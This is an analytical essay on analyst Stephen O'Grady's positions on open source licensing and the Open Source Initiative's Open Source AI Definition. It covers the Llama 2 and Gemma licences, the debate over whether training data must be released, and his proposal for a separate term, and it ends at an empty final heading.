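# Stephen O'Grady on the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition

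## O'Grady's defence of the term "open source" before the AI definition (2023 to early 2024)

Stephen O'Grady is an industry analyst who writes about software, developers and licensing on his blog, tecosystems. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, released a separate definition for artificial intelligence. O'Grady had followed the drafting, and he opposed the effort because he thought nobody should stretch the term "open source" to cover AI at all. He came to that view late. Through 2023 and into early 2024 he defended the term against companies that used it loosely, and he seems to have assumed that somebody would eventually work out what it meant for AI.

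According to his RedMonk profile, O'Grady founded the analyst firm RedMonk with James Governor in November 2002. RedMonk advises technology companies on how to work with developers, on the theory that developers now do more to decide which technology succeeds than the executives who sign the contracts. O'Grady's book *The New Kingmakers* takes its title from that theory. The companies he writes about are often his customers. In 2023 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat were paying RedMonk and Meta was not. This matters because Meta is the chief offender in what follows, while Google is the good example. In *Open source is at a crossroads*, an episode of the software podcast The Changelog, O'Grady said that RedMonk discloses its customers so that readers can catch it if it only ever praises them. He criticises Red Hat in the same 2023 post in which he criticises Meta, and his case against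 Meta rests on a licence that anyone can read.

### The Open Source Definition and the parts of a model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was founded in 1998. According to the OSI's own history, its first board chose to focus on explaining and protecting the label "open source". One of its first tasks was to write the Open Source Definition (OSD), which it adapted from guidelines Bruce Perens had drafted for Debian, a free operating system.

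The OSD lists ten conditions that a software licence must meet. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the licence must let anyone pass the software on without paying a royalty, and must allow modified versions. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The points that matter most here are 5, which forbids discrimination against any person or group, and 6, which forbids discrimination against any "field of endeavor". For example, a licence may not forbid using the program in a business or for genetic research.

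The OSD rests on an older idea, the four freedoms of the free software movement. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists them as the freedom to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to give away copies, and to give away changed copies. Studying and changing a program requires access to its source code. The OSI started its AI definition from the same freedoms, which it shortened to use, study, modify and share.

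With ordinary software, the source code and a suitable licence are enough to deliver all four. An AI model has code for training and running it, but it also has weights and training data. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The training data is the text or images from which it learns them. Someone who has only the weights and the code to run them can use the model and adjust it with further training, but cannot see what it learned from or rebuild it. Most developers who publish a model release only those two parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends calling such models "open-weight", since their developers withhold the training code and data.

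A software licence may not cover all of these parts. Open source licences are copyright licences, in which the owner of the copyright in the code gives everyone permission to use it on certain terms. Courts accept that code can be copyrighted. It is less certain that weights can be, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, because copyright requires a human author and a training run produces the weights automatically. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, there is no copyright to license. Much of the training data usually belongs to other people, who may still assert their rights whatever the licence on the weights allows. In the summer of 2026, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described the use of standard open source licences for weights as a matter of active debate. O'Grady had raised the difficulty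 in 2023, when he told The Changelog that the weights were basically a string of numbers and wondered whether anyone could license them.

### "Why Open Source Matters"

An InfoWorld column by Matt Asay, who had earlier worked at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, prompted O'Grady to write that summer. In *The open source licensing war is over*, Asay (2023) admitted that Llama 2, the language model Meta had just released, did not meet the OSD. He thought the people complaining about this were right "in a pedantic sort of way" but that their complaint was irrelevant. He pointed out that developers had put millions of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub without any licence, and no disaster had followed. When AWS had asked developers how they judged a cloud provider's leadership in open source, their top answer was making it easy to deploy the open source software they already liked. Contributing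 code did not make the top three. Asay also cited O'Grady's business partner, Governor, who had said more than ten years earlier that younger developers no longer cared about licences. Asay concluded that Llama 2 was "open enough" for practically everyone and that whether it was open source "doesn't really matter".

O'Grady (2023) opened *Why Open Source Matters*, published on 3 August, with that last remark and conceded its factual premise. He agreed that developers don't care much about licensing and never have; many pick a licence by copying the one on a project they admire. But he argued that they don't need to care, because the OSD rules out restrictions on use, so a developer who picks up an open source library never has to ask how many users the company has or how much money it makes. He added that developers are paid to think about the software in front of them, not about where the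 industry's licensing will stand in ten years. He compared inferring from their indifference that the definition is unimportant to inferring from the public's indifference that climate change is unimportant.

On the podcast some weeks later, he called Asay's argument "nonsense" and gave a more practical version of his own argument. A developer at a startup may not know the company's revenue, and so cannot tell whether a licence with a revenue limit permits the use. He also recalled working early in his career on a system for showing medical images to doctors at home. He had finally found a plug-in that could display an obscure image format, but management asked about its licence, which turned out to be unusable for the client, and he had to find another plug-in.

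The AWS survey fits the explanation quite well, because open source licences let a cloud company sell services built on popular software, which is how AWS can make that software easy to deploy. The unlicensed projects on GitHub fit less well. Code without a licence generally comes with no permission to reuse it, so the OSD doesn't protect developers who use it anyway. They are taking a legal risk, mostly without consequences. At least some developers, then, seem simply not to care about licensing, and O'Grady's point about short horizons has to explain more of the indifference than his point about the definition.

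O'Grady sorted people into three camps. By far the largest does not care about the definition. A much smaller one wants to protect it, and gets called pedantic for doing so. The third wants to change it, and O'Grady said bluntly that this camp is mostly vendors and their investors, who want the marketing value of the words "open source" together with the exclusivity of a proprietary product. He did not object to restrictive licences as such, provided vendors called the result something else, and he offered "source available" and "shared source" as names. *Open Source Under Attack*, from the analyst firm Forrester, pointed out the oddity in Asay's position, since the vendors' insistence on the label is itself a sign that the label matters.

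O'Grady's main argument in the post draws on Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. He granted that a single vendor who adds a restriction and still says "open source" does little damage, because the industry is so big. But if every vendor did it, he argued, each project would carry its own restrictions, some would conflict with others, and some users could not use the resulting software at all. He asked readers to imagine a Linux that Facebook could use but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not. He considered this the optimistic case, because vendors had already changed their licences without asking anyone, some of them more than once, and the restrictions were getting heavier. He thought it would be even worse if ordinary users could no longer tell an open source licence from a restricted one.

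O'Grady had already used the same passage of Kant in RedMonk's *The Cyclical Theory of Open Source*, an earlier post about database companies that wrote licences to stop AWS from reselling their software. Unlike the later post, it includes evidence that RedMonk knew of several large companies that had paid for such software and then banned any further use of it, for fear that an unpaid copy was running somewhere in the company. O'Grady also admitted there that he had expected these licences to be a passing fad and had been "laughably" wrong. The admission helps his argument. Kant's test does not predict anything by itself, and a vendor could reply that its competitors will do as they like whatever it decides. That reply is weaker if each new restrictive licence makes the next easier to justify, as O'Grady thought was happening.

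The podcast's hosts raised a stronger objection. Many companies already refuse software under the GPL, an OSI-approved licence that requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changes on the same terms. So developers do have to think about licences, even those that meet the OSD. O'Grady answered that the GPL's duties depend on what people do with the code, which a developer can know, while the new restrictions depend on who is using it and how rich they are. These do seem to be different kinds of burden, but the GPL example still weakens the claim in his post that anyone can understand an open source licence with "no lawyer needed".

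### The Llama 2 licence

On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2 as the next generation of "our open source large language model". Two clauses show how far its licence was from meeting the OSD.

Under Section 2 of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a company has no rights without Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 2 came out. Meta may refuse permission for any reason. The clause doesn't cover companies that passed 700 million later, so in effect it applies only to a handful of companies that were Meta's largest rivals in the summer of 2023. This violates point 5 of the OSD, which forbids discrimination against groups.

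The other clause, in section 1, forbids everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, except models derived from Llama 2. A university laboratory that trained its own model on Llama 2's answers would break the licence just as Google would. Building language models is a field of endeavour, so the clause conflicts with point 6.

The OSI reached the same verdict by slightly different reasoning. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* cited the clause on large companies and, for point 6, Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, a list of forbidden purposes that the licence incorporates. The OSI objected to such lists because nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be good, and it argued that even a duty to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust. It did not dispute that Meta might want to keep competitors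 out, but it asked Meta to stop using the term "open source". It also added the reservation "even assuming" that the term can apply to a large language model at all, which O'Grady later turned into a position of his own.

Asay and O'Grady were both a little careless in describing this licence. Asay wrote that its only restriction was a ban on commercial use, but Meta allowed commercial use to nearly everyone. Read correctly, the 700 million clause helps his argument because it excludes so few companies, though the clause about other models weakens it because it binds every developer he had in mind. O'Grady's comparison with Linux overstates the licence's restrictions. Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the Llama 2 launch, and any excluded company could apply for a licence. A closer parallel would be a Linux that Amazon could run only with Facebook's permission, which the OSD would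 also rule out.

### Gemma, and "open" without "source"

O'Grady told The Changelog that AI licensing was "fractally more complex" than software licensing and might need a new class of licences. He said the OSI had too little money and staff to correct a company of Meta's size every time it briefed the press. If he had to bet, he said, the term "open source" would be "pretty damaged" within a couple of years. In December 2023 he discussed AI and open data on a podcast panel with Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director. Maffulli said, in a remark quoted in Metacast's *The Intersection of Open Source and AI* (2023), that mixing and modifying data is completely different from mixing and modifying software. O'Grady doubted that a foundation for open data would attract the companies that make the models, because they had already done most of what they wanted and felt legally safe enough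 to promise to cover their users' losses in court.

Then, on 21 February 2024, Google gave O'Grady an example to point to. It released Gemma, a pair of small models whose weights anyone could download, and called them "open models". In its announcement, *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Google explained that it valued the definition of open source and that existing open source concepts "can't always be directly applied to AI systems".

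O'Grady published *AI: The Difference Between Open and Open Source* (2024) five days later. By then, some people were blaming the OSI for the misuse of the term because it had not yet produced a definition for AI. O'Grady thought this excused the vendors too easily. He argued that even without a definition, some licences could be ruled out. A licence that limits users by their number or revenue would fail under any definition the OSI might write, whatever it required about weights or data. Vendors could therefore respect the term immediately, and he saw Gemma as evidence that they would lose nothing by doing so, because the market received it as an open model and Google got full credit for releasing it.

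O'Grady was praising only the name, not the licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the models before Gemma 4, prohibit a list of uses, require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same prohibitions, and reserve Google's right to restrict, remotely if necessary, any use it believes breaks the terms. Point 6 of the OSD therefore excludes Gemma, as it does Llama 2. His praise is consistent with what he had written in August, when he asked only that vendors not call restricted code open source. As he himself reported, though, the technology site The Verge called Gemma open source anyway, so Google's accurate labelling, while it had done the company no harm, had not prevented the confusion.

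Google eventually changed the licence as well, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. It was the first Gemma with an OSI-approved licence, and Google told developers in *Gemma 4* (2026) that they could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". This is close to the argument O'Grady made in 2023, though here a vendor is making it about its own product.

O'Grady's negative test could detect only restrictions on use, which Apache 2.0 removes, so it gives no answer for a model with an approved licence and undisclosed training data. He knew this in February 2024, when the OSI was still drafting its definition. He wrote that source code was "but one small piece of an AI model" and left open whether a definition should cover the training data or only the weights. He already saw that requiring everything would be difficult, because a project trained on datasets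 from all over the internet could not realistically include them in its release.

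## The training-data question in the draft definition (summer 2024)

The OSI had been looking for its own answer since 2022. According to its account of the process, it first proposed a consultation that would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would end up with no clear meaning, or that European regulators would define it without consulting anyone. The OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which ruled out any standard so strict that no existing system qualified.

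### How training datasets became optional

The OSI hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, to run a "co-design" process, in which people who build AI, use it or live with its effects would write the definition together. In early 2024, 32 volunteers joined four working groups. Some had answered a public call, and Do Big Good had invited others, many of them from Africa and Asia. One group looked at Llama 2, one at the research model Pythia, one at the multilingual model BLOOM and one at the computer-vision library OpenCV.

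The members went through a list of components and voted on whether people need each one to use, study, modify or share the system. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good added up the votes across all four groups and all four freedoms, and published the ranking in *Report on working group recommendations*. Training code was rated "required", the code for preparing data "likely required", and training datasets only "maybe required". Joyce put the cutoff just above "maybe" because votes dropped sharply there. The OSI later called the cutoff arbitrary, and said it wanted to see whether a definition without datasets would still exclude models like Llama.

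The vote totals don't show which freedoms people thought the training datasets were needed for. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *We heard you* that September, an OSI representative broke down the datasets' 20 votes. Thirteen people thought the data necessary for studying a system, six for modifying it, one for using it and nobody for sharing it. Someone who considered the data essential for studying and modifying a model, but irrelevant to running it, could give the data at most two votes, while the code for running the model could receive four. A middling total is therefore compatible with the critics' view that leaving out the data sacrifices two of the four freedoms.

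Sam Johnston, a developer with his own open source AI project, disputed even the count. He found 28 votes and traced the difference to the Llama 2 group, the only one whose members could also vote against a component. Two of its members worked for Meta. The OSI removed the negative votes, counted again and reported the same result. Johnston's table doesn't show that datasets outranked training code, because it splits training code across several rows. But he was right that the vote settled little. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who had voted in the Llama 2 group to require the data, thought the members had split about evenly and asked the OSI to stop presenting the outcome as a consensus. The OSI had told its members in its June *Members Newsletter* (2024) that the working groups had voted the full dataset "unnecessary".

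### What "data information" means

By June, the Open Source Initiative's draft had reached version 0.0.8, which required developers to release the weights, the code and "data information". It listed the datasets themselves among optional components whose inclusion "is appreciated".

Data information covers where the training data came from, how the developer chose, labelled and cleaned it, and what it contains. The description must be detailed enough for a "skilled person" to rebuild the system, so a vague public summary isn't enough, but the developer needn't write for beginners. The draft doesn't specify how much money or computing power this person has. The rebuilt system must be "substantially equivalent" to the original. Requiring an identical one would be unworkable because, as a participant pointed out on the Open Source Initiative's forum, two training runs on the same data produce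 different weights unless the hardware matches exactly. The person rebuilding the system may use "the same or similar data", so they can replace any data that is unavailable.

In the OSI's mid-June post *Explaining the concept of Data information*, its director, Maffulli, gave an example of such a replacement. A company trains a model on posts it has licensed directly from Reddit, under a licence nobody else has. The model still counts as open source if the company describes its work well enough for another developer to build an equivalent model from the Reddit pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

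One forum member asked how anybody could judge whether a description of the training data was good enough without rebuilding the model. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 24 June, Maffulli answered that students at Carnegie Mellon University would test whether the description was sufficient or the full dataset was needed. The OSI was therefore defending the draft's central claim before it had been tested. In a forum thread about version 0.0.8, the OSI accepted that some vagueness would remain and suggested asking whether people have what they need to "fork" the system, or take a copy and develop it separately. This test is easier to pass than rebuilding the model, and it isn't obvious that the two belong in the same definition.

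Maffulli's reasons for not requiring the data were mostly legal. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a large open dataset that was taken offline after a copyright complaint in the United States, though it seemed legal to share in Japan. If a definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan. A model might also stop being open source, along with everything people had built on it, when somebody withdrew its data. He also mentioned federated learning, which trains a model on data held in many places without collecting it, so there is no dataset to release.

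Felix Reda, a copyright specialist and former member of the European Parliament, made what seems to me the best argument for the draft on the OSI's forum. Copyright law in the EU, Japan and Singapore contains exceptions that let developers copy protected works to train AI. In the EU, those exceptions allow copying but not publishing the copies. A developer could therefore legally train on a web page whose owner had not opted out, but would break the law by putting the same page into a public dataset. If open source required publishing the training data, open source developers would lose the benefit of the exceptions while proprietary developers kept it. Reda added that a dataset on the internet has to be legal in every country where people can download it, and that works in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another.

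This argument doesn't establish that a description gives users the same freedom as the data. In a later post, *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the OSI tried to show that open source had always tolerated such gaps. The text editor Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's proprietary system libraries. In the same way, a hospital that can't share its X-rays could publish its code, its method and an anonymised sample, and others could train a bone cancer detector on their own X-rays. Johnston objected in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that one can run Emacs on a Mac and check what it does, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training data. I think he is right about the difference. A substitute for a system library has to perform the same functions, and programmers can check that it does, but nobody has a comparable specification for a substitute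 set of X-rays.

### "AI Conundrums"

O'Grady discussed the question that summer with two people who thought the data mattered a great deal. In an unsponsored RedMonk conversation released on 26 June 2024, he interviewed Jason Warner, GitHub's former chief technology officer and the chief executive of Poolside, which builds AI for programming. Warner thought a company that doesn't show its training data isn't open by any definition. He compared releasing only the weights to releasing an .exe file and calling it open source. An .exe file is a compiled program that people can run but can't easily read.

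The comparison works better for studying a model than for changing it. Sam Hartman, a long-standing Debian developer, pointed out on the OSI's forum that he couldn't afford to retrain even a fairly small model such as Mistral 7B. To modify one, he would start from the weights and train them further, whereas developers can rarely modify a program by starting from its compiled form. He expected to learn more from a good description of the data than from the data itself. Warner also had a commercial interest, as he was telling businesses that they should be able to inspect Poolside's training data and urging them to ask the same of its competitors. Letting customers inspect a dataset gives much less access than letting anyone download it.

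Julia Ferraioli, then an open source AI strategist at AWS, had a more exact test. She explained it in RedMonk's *The New Builders*, a conversation with O'Grady that AWS sponsored and RedMonk released on 9 July. Her test was whether you could still recreate the system after taking away one part. If you couldn't, the system without that part would probably fail the four freedoms. She meant retraining the model from scratch, and specifically excluded fine-tuning, the further training of existing weights that Hartman had in mind.

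Ferraioli's test is close to the OSI's draft, since both depend on whether someone could build the system again. But the OSI thought a skilled person could do this with similar data and good instructions, while Ferraioli wanted to be able to inspect the data the developer had actually used and make different choices about it. She could not learn what was in that data from an equivalent model trained on other data.

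In RedMonk's *AI Conundrums*, which appeared on 3 July, between the two conversations, O'Grady discussed an argument that Ferraioli had published the week before. Ferraioli argued that people can run and share a system if they have the weights and the code, but that without the data, and a sure way to reproduce it, they have no guarantee that they can study the whole system or "modify it deeply". O'Grady wrote, "This is correct." The word "deeply" allows that Hartman's kind of modification, fine-tuning, is possible without the data, but O'Grady plainly thought the definition should protect more than that.

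He then argued that requiring the data was about as bad. His first objection, which he had already raised in February, was that nobody can put a dataset the size of the internet in a code repository. He also doubted that people could navigate or evaluate such a dataset if they had it. He had put this second doubt to Warner a week earlier, and Warner had admitted that there was "an impracticality" to his own proposal. But Warner had also said that perhaps 200 people read the source code of Linux, and that the possibility of reading it is still worth having. Auditors could take samples, and companies could build search tools. O'Grady had agreed then that what mattered was having the option. Warner's answer deals fairly well with the difficulty of evaluating a huge dataset. It does less to solve the difficulty of distributing one, though Johnston later noted that AWS already hosts Common Crawl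 for free, so a developer who had trained on it could point to it.

The second objection was legal. O'Grady recalled a client, many years earlier, with two datasets whose licences forbade combining them on disk. The lawyers decided that "disk" meant spinning disks, and allowed the client to combine the data in memory instead. The story shows how oddly the law can treat data, but it concerns the private use of licensed datasets, not their publication. Reda's account of the European exceptions is much more relevant. O'Grady wasn't sure that a licence could lawfully require anyone to release data, and left that question to lawyers. He expected that many developers wouldn't know whether they were allowed to release their data, because the courts had not yet decided the relevant cases. When in doubt, he thought, they would choose a licence that isn't open source.

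Johnston answered this too, writing that hardly anyone was still insisting on openly licensed data. He thought it was enough for the public to be able to get the data somewhere, even if someone else held the copyright. Developers then wouldn't have to republish most web pages. This comes close to what Reda had described, a precise record of which page the developer had copied and when. It leaves out private data such as the hospital's X-rays, which was acceptable to Johnston but not to the OSI.

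### Would a strict definition drive vendors away?

O'Grady's third objection, about outcomes, is the most interesting and least certain part of the post. If the definition required full datasets, few existing systems would qualify. That would be tolerable if a reasonable number of projects could comply before long, but he saw no sign that they could. Vendors would then conclude that the goal was out of reach and stop trying. They could call their models merely "open", as Google had done with Gemma, or call them "open source" regardless, as Meta had done with Llama. Since companies want the label and the press rarely challenges them, he thought most would stop even pretending to care what the OSI said, which would help destroy the term the OSI was trying to protect.

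The first step in this argument is sound. O'Grady took the phrase "few existing systems qualify" from Ferraioli, who had wanted the training data despite that concern. The OSI's first checks support the claim. Pythia and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, met the draft definition. Llama, Grok, Mistral and Falcon did not, because their developers had not published data information, and BLOOM and StarCoder failed because their licences restricted use.

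But those results are a problem for the rest of the argument, because the draft that produced them didn't require datasets. Nearly all the well-known models failed even this lenient version. If vendors give up when a standard seems unattainable, they had reason to give up on this one, unless they were much more willing to describe their data than to release it. There was reason to doubt that they were. Warner thought the larger companies hid their data because some of it was private or came from a grey market, and a detailed description would expose this almost as well as the files would. Maffulli himself observed that developers who are open about their sources are easier to sue. After volunteers tried the draft on 13 systems, he also noticed that the developers who released their training code were the same ones who released their datasets. The looser rule apparently helped mainly Pythia,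 whose dataset had been public until the copyright complaint.

O'Grady's prediction that vendors would stop trying is a conjecture, which he signalled with phrases like "it seems more likely". It relies on his first two objections, and he offered no example of a vendor that had tried to meet a strict standard and given up. The Allen Institute had provided some evidence to the contrary when it moved Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, although Maffulli thought the legal doubts about its contents remained. Johnston argued that a demanding definition would encourage people to create more open data, just as the original one had encouraged them to write open source software when there was very little of it.

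O'Grady did have evidence for the last step, from Google and Meta, but it shows less than he needed. Both companies chose their labels before any definition of open source AI existed, so neither was reacting to a strict one. Meta's licence would have disqualified Llama however lenient the OSI was about data. Google respected the term even though no attainable standard was in sight. The two cases do show that a vendor could misuse the label without visible consequences, which is a good reason to worry about the term "open source" under any definition.

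O'Grady claimed only that a strict rule might backfire, and he ended the post without choosing between the two positions. Amazon was still a RedMonk customer, but that doesn't seem to have decided the question for him, since he had just rejected an AWS employee's conclusion even though AWS was paying for their conversation.

The OSI still found O'Grady's post useful. In September Maffulli described data information as a working hypothesis for solving "what Redmonk called the AI conundrums", although the OSI had adopted it in March, months before O'Grady wrote. O'Grady's post had called a definition that left out the training data "problematic", but Johnston complained that the OSI now quoted its passage about outcomes in all its presentations as an argument for leaving the data out.

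## The case for a separate term and the release of version 1.0 (October 2024)

On 22 October 2024, in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, O'Grady rejected the idea that a definition of open source AI could be both true to open source and useful to people who build AI. Both positions he had weighed in July assumed that it could. After months of following the drafting and talking to the people involved, he no longer thought the term "open source" "can or should be extended into the AI world". The title refers to a suspension bridge in Washington state that swayed in the wind from the first day of construction, opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later.

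O'Grady's post came late in the process. According to LWN's *OSI readies controversial Open AI definition*, the OSI's board was due to vote five days after the post appeared. The OSI had already announced in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments* that it would only fix bugs from the first release candidate on, which ruled out a change of name.

### Apples and apple pie

O'Grady first argues that software and AI are as different as apples and apple pie. Source code is only one ingredient of an AI project, and usually not the most important one. Copyright may not cover some of the other ingredients, such as embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that represent pieces of data.

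Mark Collier, the chief operating officer of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who had taken part in the drafting, accepted nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion. In All Things Open's *The Open Source AI definition*, he argued that AI needs its own definition because the OSD doesn't fully cover datasets and weights. He first wanted to require the raw data, but changed his mind for two reasons. Source code gives a computer explicit instructions, while data influences a model only through patterns. Also, anyone can rebuild a program from its source, while rebuilding a frontier model might cost $100 billion. That figure was far more than anyone had spent on training a model, but his point would still hold at $100 million.

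People often extend words by analogy, so the difference between code and AI doesn't by itself rule out using "open source" for both. The policy group Open Future argued in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that "open source" has to rest on analogy when applied to AI. It added that the closest analogue of source code is the training data, which the OSI had decided not to require in full. However, people with similar ideals for research papers and datasets have managed well enough with the terms "open access" and "open data".

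O'Grady worried more about the OSD than about the new AI definition. An AI definition would have to contain compromises, and he feared that people who disliked them would lose faith in the OSD as well. Gaël Blondelle of the OSI's board argued that doing nothing would have weakened the OSI's position on the OSD, because vendors were already calling things open source that clearly weren't. He made the argument at a public question session on 29 October, which Brockmeier reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024).

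The first reactions favoured O'Grady. On 31 October, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends software users' rights, wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that he could no longer tell people, as he always had, that anything the OSI called open source gave them the rights they deserved. In Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition, said that somebody would now write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the troublesome rights. But both are activists who have invested decades in the term, and their dismay doesn't show that companies had begun to trust OSI-approved licences any less.

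### "If you're explaining, you're losing"

O'Grady took this saying from politics. Those he called idealists held that a model without its training data doesn't provide the four freedoms. The OSI replied that the AI researchers it had consulted considered the weights more important than the data. O'Grady didn't say who was right, but he noticed that the OSI needed several paragraphs to make its case while the idealists needed one sentence.

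He illustrated this with two imaginary headlines. In one, the OSI requires software developers to release all their source code but doesn't require AI developers to release all their training data. In the other, the OSI would like all the data released, but this is legally difficult and hardly anyone could use so large a dataset, so it has invented four categories of data, which the article will now explain. He thought the first, shorter headline would win, even though he believed only two or three organisations could rebuild a large foundation model even with all the data.

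The first release candidate had introduced the four categories, which sort training data by what the law allows a developer to do with it. The Open Source Initiative describes them in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which also gives the example of hospital records used below.

| Class of data | Example | What the developer must do, according to the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The two trillion tokens of permissively licensed text that the French company Pleias released in November 2024 | Share it |
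| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Copyrighted web pages | Say in detail where to find it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | A photo agency's archive | Say in detail where to get it |
| Unshareable: the developer can't pass it on, for reasons such as privacy | A hospital's patient records | Describe it well enough for another hospital to build a matching dataset from its own patients |

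O'Grady found these distinctions "subtle, slippery and legalistic". The OSI had trouble with them too. When it announced the first candidate, it admitted that it had been so focused on data nobody can share that it had failed to make clear the basic rule that developers must share the data they can.

None of this makes the definition wrong, and O'Grady allowed that the OSI's view of the weights might be correct. Software licensing has worked despite its own complications. Maffulli pointed out in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* that the GPL, for example, lets developers leave out the source code of standard operating system components. Matt Barker of the security company Venafi also told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that few people know the OSD by heart.

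The Open Source Initiative (OSI) publishes a list of approved licences, so anybody can check whether a licence is on it without knowing the Open Source Definition (OSD). O'Grady mentions the list only in passing, but it makes his argument much stronger. The OSI has no plans for a similar list of AI systems. It reviews legal documents, not individual models, and it calls its early tests of models a learning exercise, not a certification. Someone therefore has to read each developer's account of the training data and judge whether a skilled person could rebuild the system from it. In 2023 O'Grady had defended the OSD because it spared developers this kind of work. An AI definition that requires expert judgement for every model might be correct but much less useful to them than the OSD.

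"How we passed the AI conundrums", from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), replies to O'Grady by name, but it addresses his July post. Discussion of the reply on the OSI's forum had ended by 9 October, two weeks before "The Narrows Bridge" appeared. Its argument that the definition is a floor on which others can build is still relevant. Debian, for example, accepts only open source programs that also run on several kinds of hardware, and a cautious company could likewise use only open source AI trained on open data. This is a good answer for a customer who wants something stricter, but it does little about the short headline, because the idealists object that the floor is too low.

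At the question session in October, Tracy Hinds, who chaired the OSI's board, reduced the test to "Can I fork it?" Unfortunately, the OSI still has to explain itself when a critic asks how anyone can fork a model without its data.

### A new name

O'Grady then asked what a definition would change. Meta had ignored the OSD, which the industry had accepted for years, so he saw no reason to expect it to follow a newer and more disputed document.

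Meta behaved as O'Grady expected. When the definition was released, a Meta spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition", according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Open Future took the objection as a sign that the definition was already putting pressure on companies. Meta evidently cared enough about the label to defend it, but a press statement takes little effort, and Meta kept using the term. The OSI later acknowledged in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the AI definition isn't needed to rule out Llama 3, whose licences fail the OSD on the same two points as Llama 2's.

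O'Grady proposed keeping the work on the definition but using a term other than "open source", and he cited Fair Source as a precedent. Sentry, a company that makes software for tracking errors, had published the code of its product Codecov under a licence that forbade competing uses, and had called it open source. Adam Jacob, a founder of the software company Chef, urged Sentry to find its own term, and a year later it chose "Fair Source". Anyone can read Fair Source code and, with a few restrictions that protect the producer's business, use and change it. After a delay, the code becomes open source. *The Historical Case for Fair Source*, an essay from within Sentry, says that one purpose of the new term was to reduce the pressure to change the OSD. O'Grady wanted a new term for AI to reduce that pressure too.

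He thought everyone would gain something:

- Idealists could concentrate on protecting the OSD. They could also afford to be less strict about AI, since nobody would be invoking the four freedoms, and Meta could no longer excuse itself by saying that open AI had no accepted definition.
- Pragmatists could work out a compromise on data without having to measure it against the OSD, and would be less likely to end up with a standard that few or no models meet.
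- Vendors would get most of the marketing benefit of "open source" without the constant criticism.
- The OSI could end more than a year of infighting and shield the OSD from the fallout.

He didn't much mind what the name was. "Public AI" seemed promising to him, and so did some version of "open weights", although a participant in the drafting had warned that this could cause confusion. (In 2026 he would write that the G7 was in effect replacing "open source AI" with "open weights", as RedMonk published.)

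Fair Source gives little reason to think that a new term would bind vendors any better. It was still so new that Willison (2024), in *The Fair Source Definition*, called it "new-ish" less than two weeks before O'Grady cited it. Amanda Brock, who heads the trade body OpenUK, told ITPro in *Could 'fair source' software be the key to solving open source licensing disputes?* that it had "very limited traction". Sentry also differed from Meta in the most important respect, because it gave up the label when people complained, while Meta had heard the same complaint since July 2023 and carried on. O'Grady was offering vendors relief from criticism that Meta had shown it could live with. He doubted that a company which ignored one definition would respect another, and that doubt applies just as well to a new name. He partly admits this by making the benefits to idealists and vendors depend on "some"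 industry consensus, but he doesn't say how anyone would get Meta to join it.

The OSI could try to trademark a new term and so control who uses it, a possible advantage that O'Grady doesn't mention. Kühn observed that the OSI can't stop Meta from saying "open source" because it never secured a trademark on the phrase. Even if the OSI adopted a new term, Meta could keep using "open source".

O'Grady's position also passes his own headline test, since "no AI model is open source" is a short rule. But it is hard on the developers of OLMo and Pythia, who had released their data and code along with their weights. They would lose the label too, and might have to share the new name with companies that disclose far less. Open Future preferred to give a new name to systems that meet the OSI's definition and reserve "open source" for those that also have open training data. A volunteer in the drafting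 who posts on the news site LWN as zack had argued for two terms, or for graded levels, and lost. In *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it* (2024), zack nevertheless called the result "better than nothing". Using two terms looks like a better solution to O'Grady's problem than his own, because it would have given the idealists a simple rule and the pragmatists room to compromise. The OSI rejected it because it wanted a single yes-or-no answer.

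### The text of version 1.0

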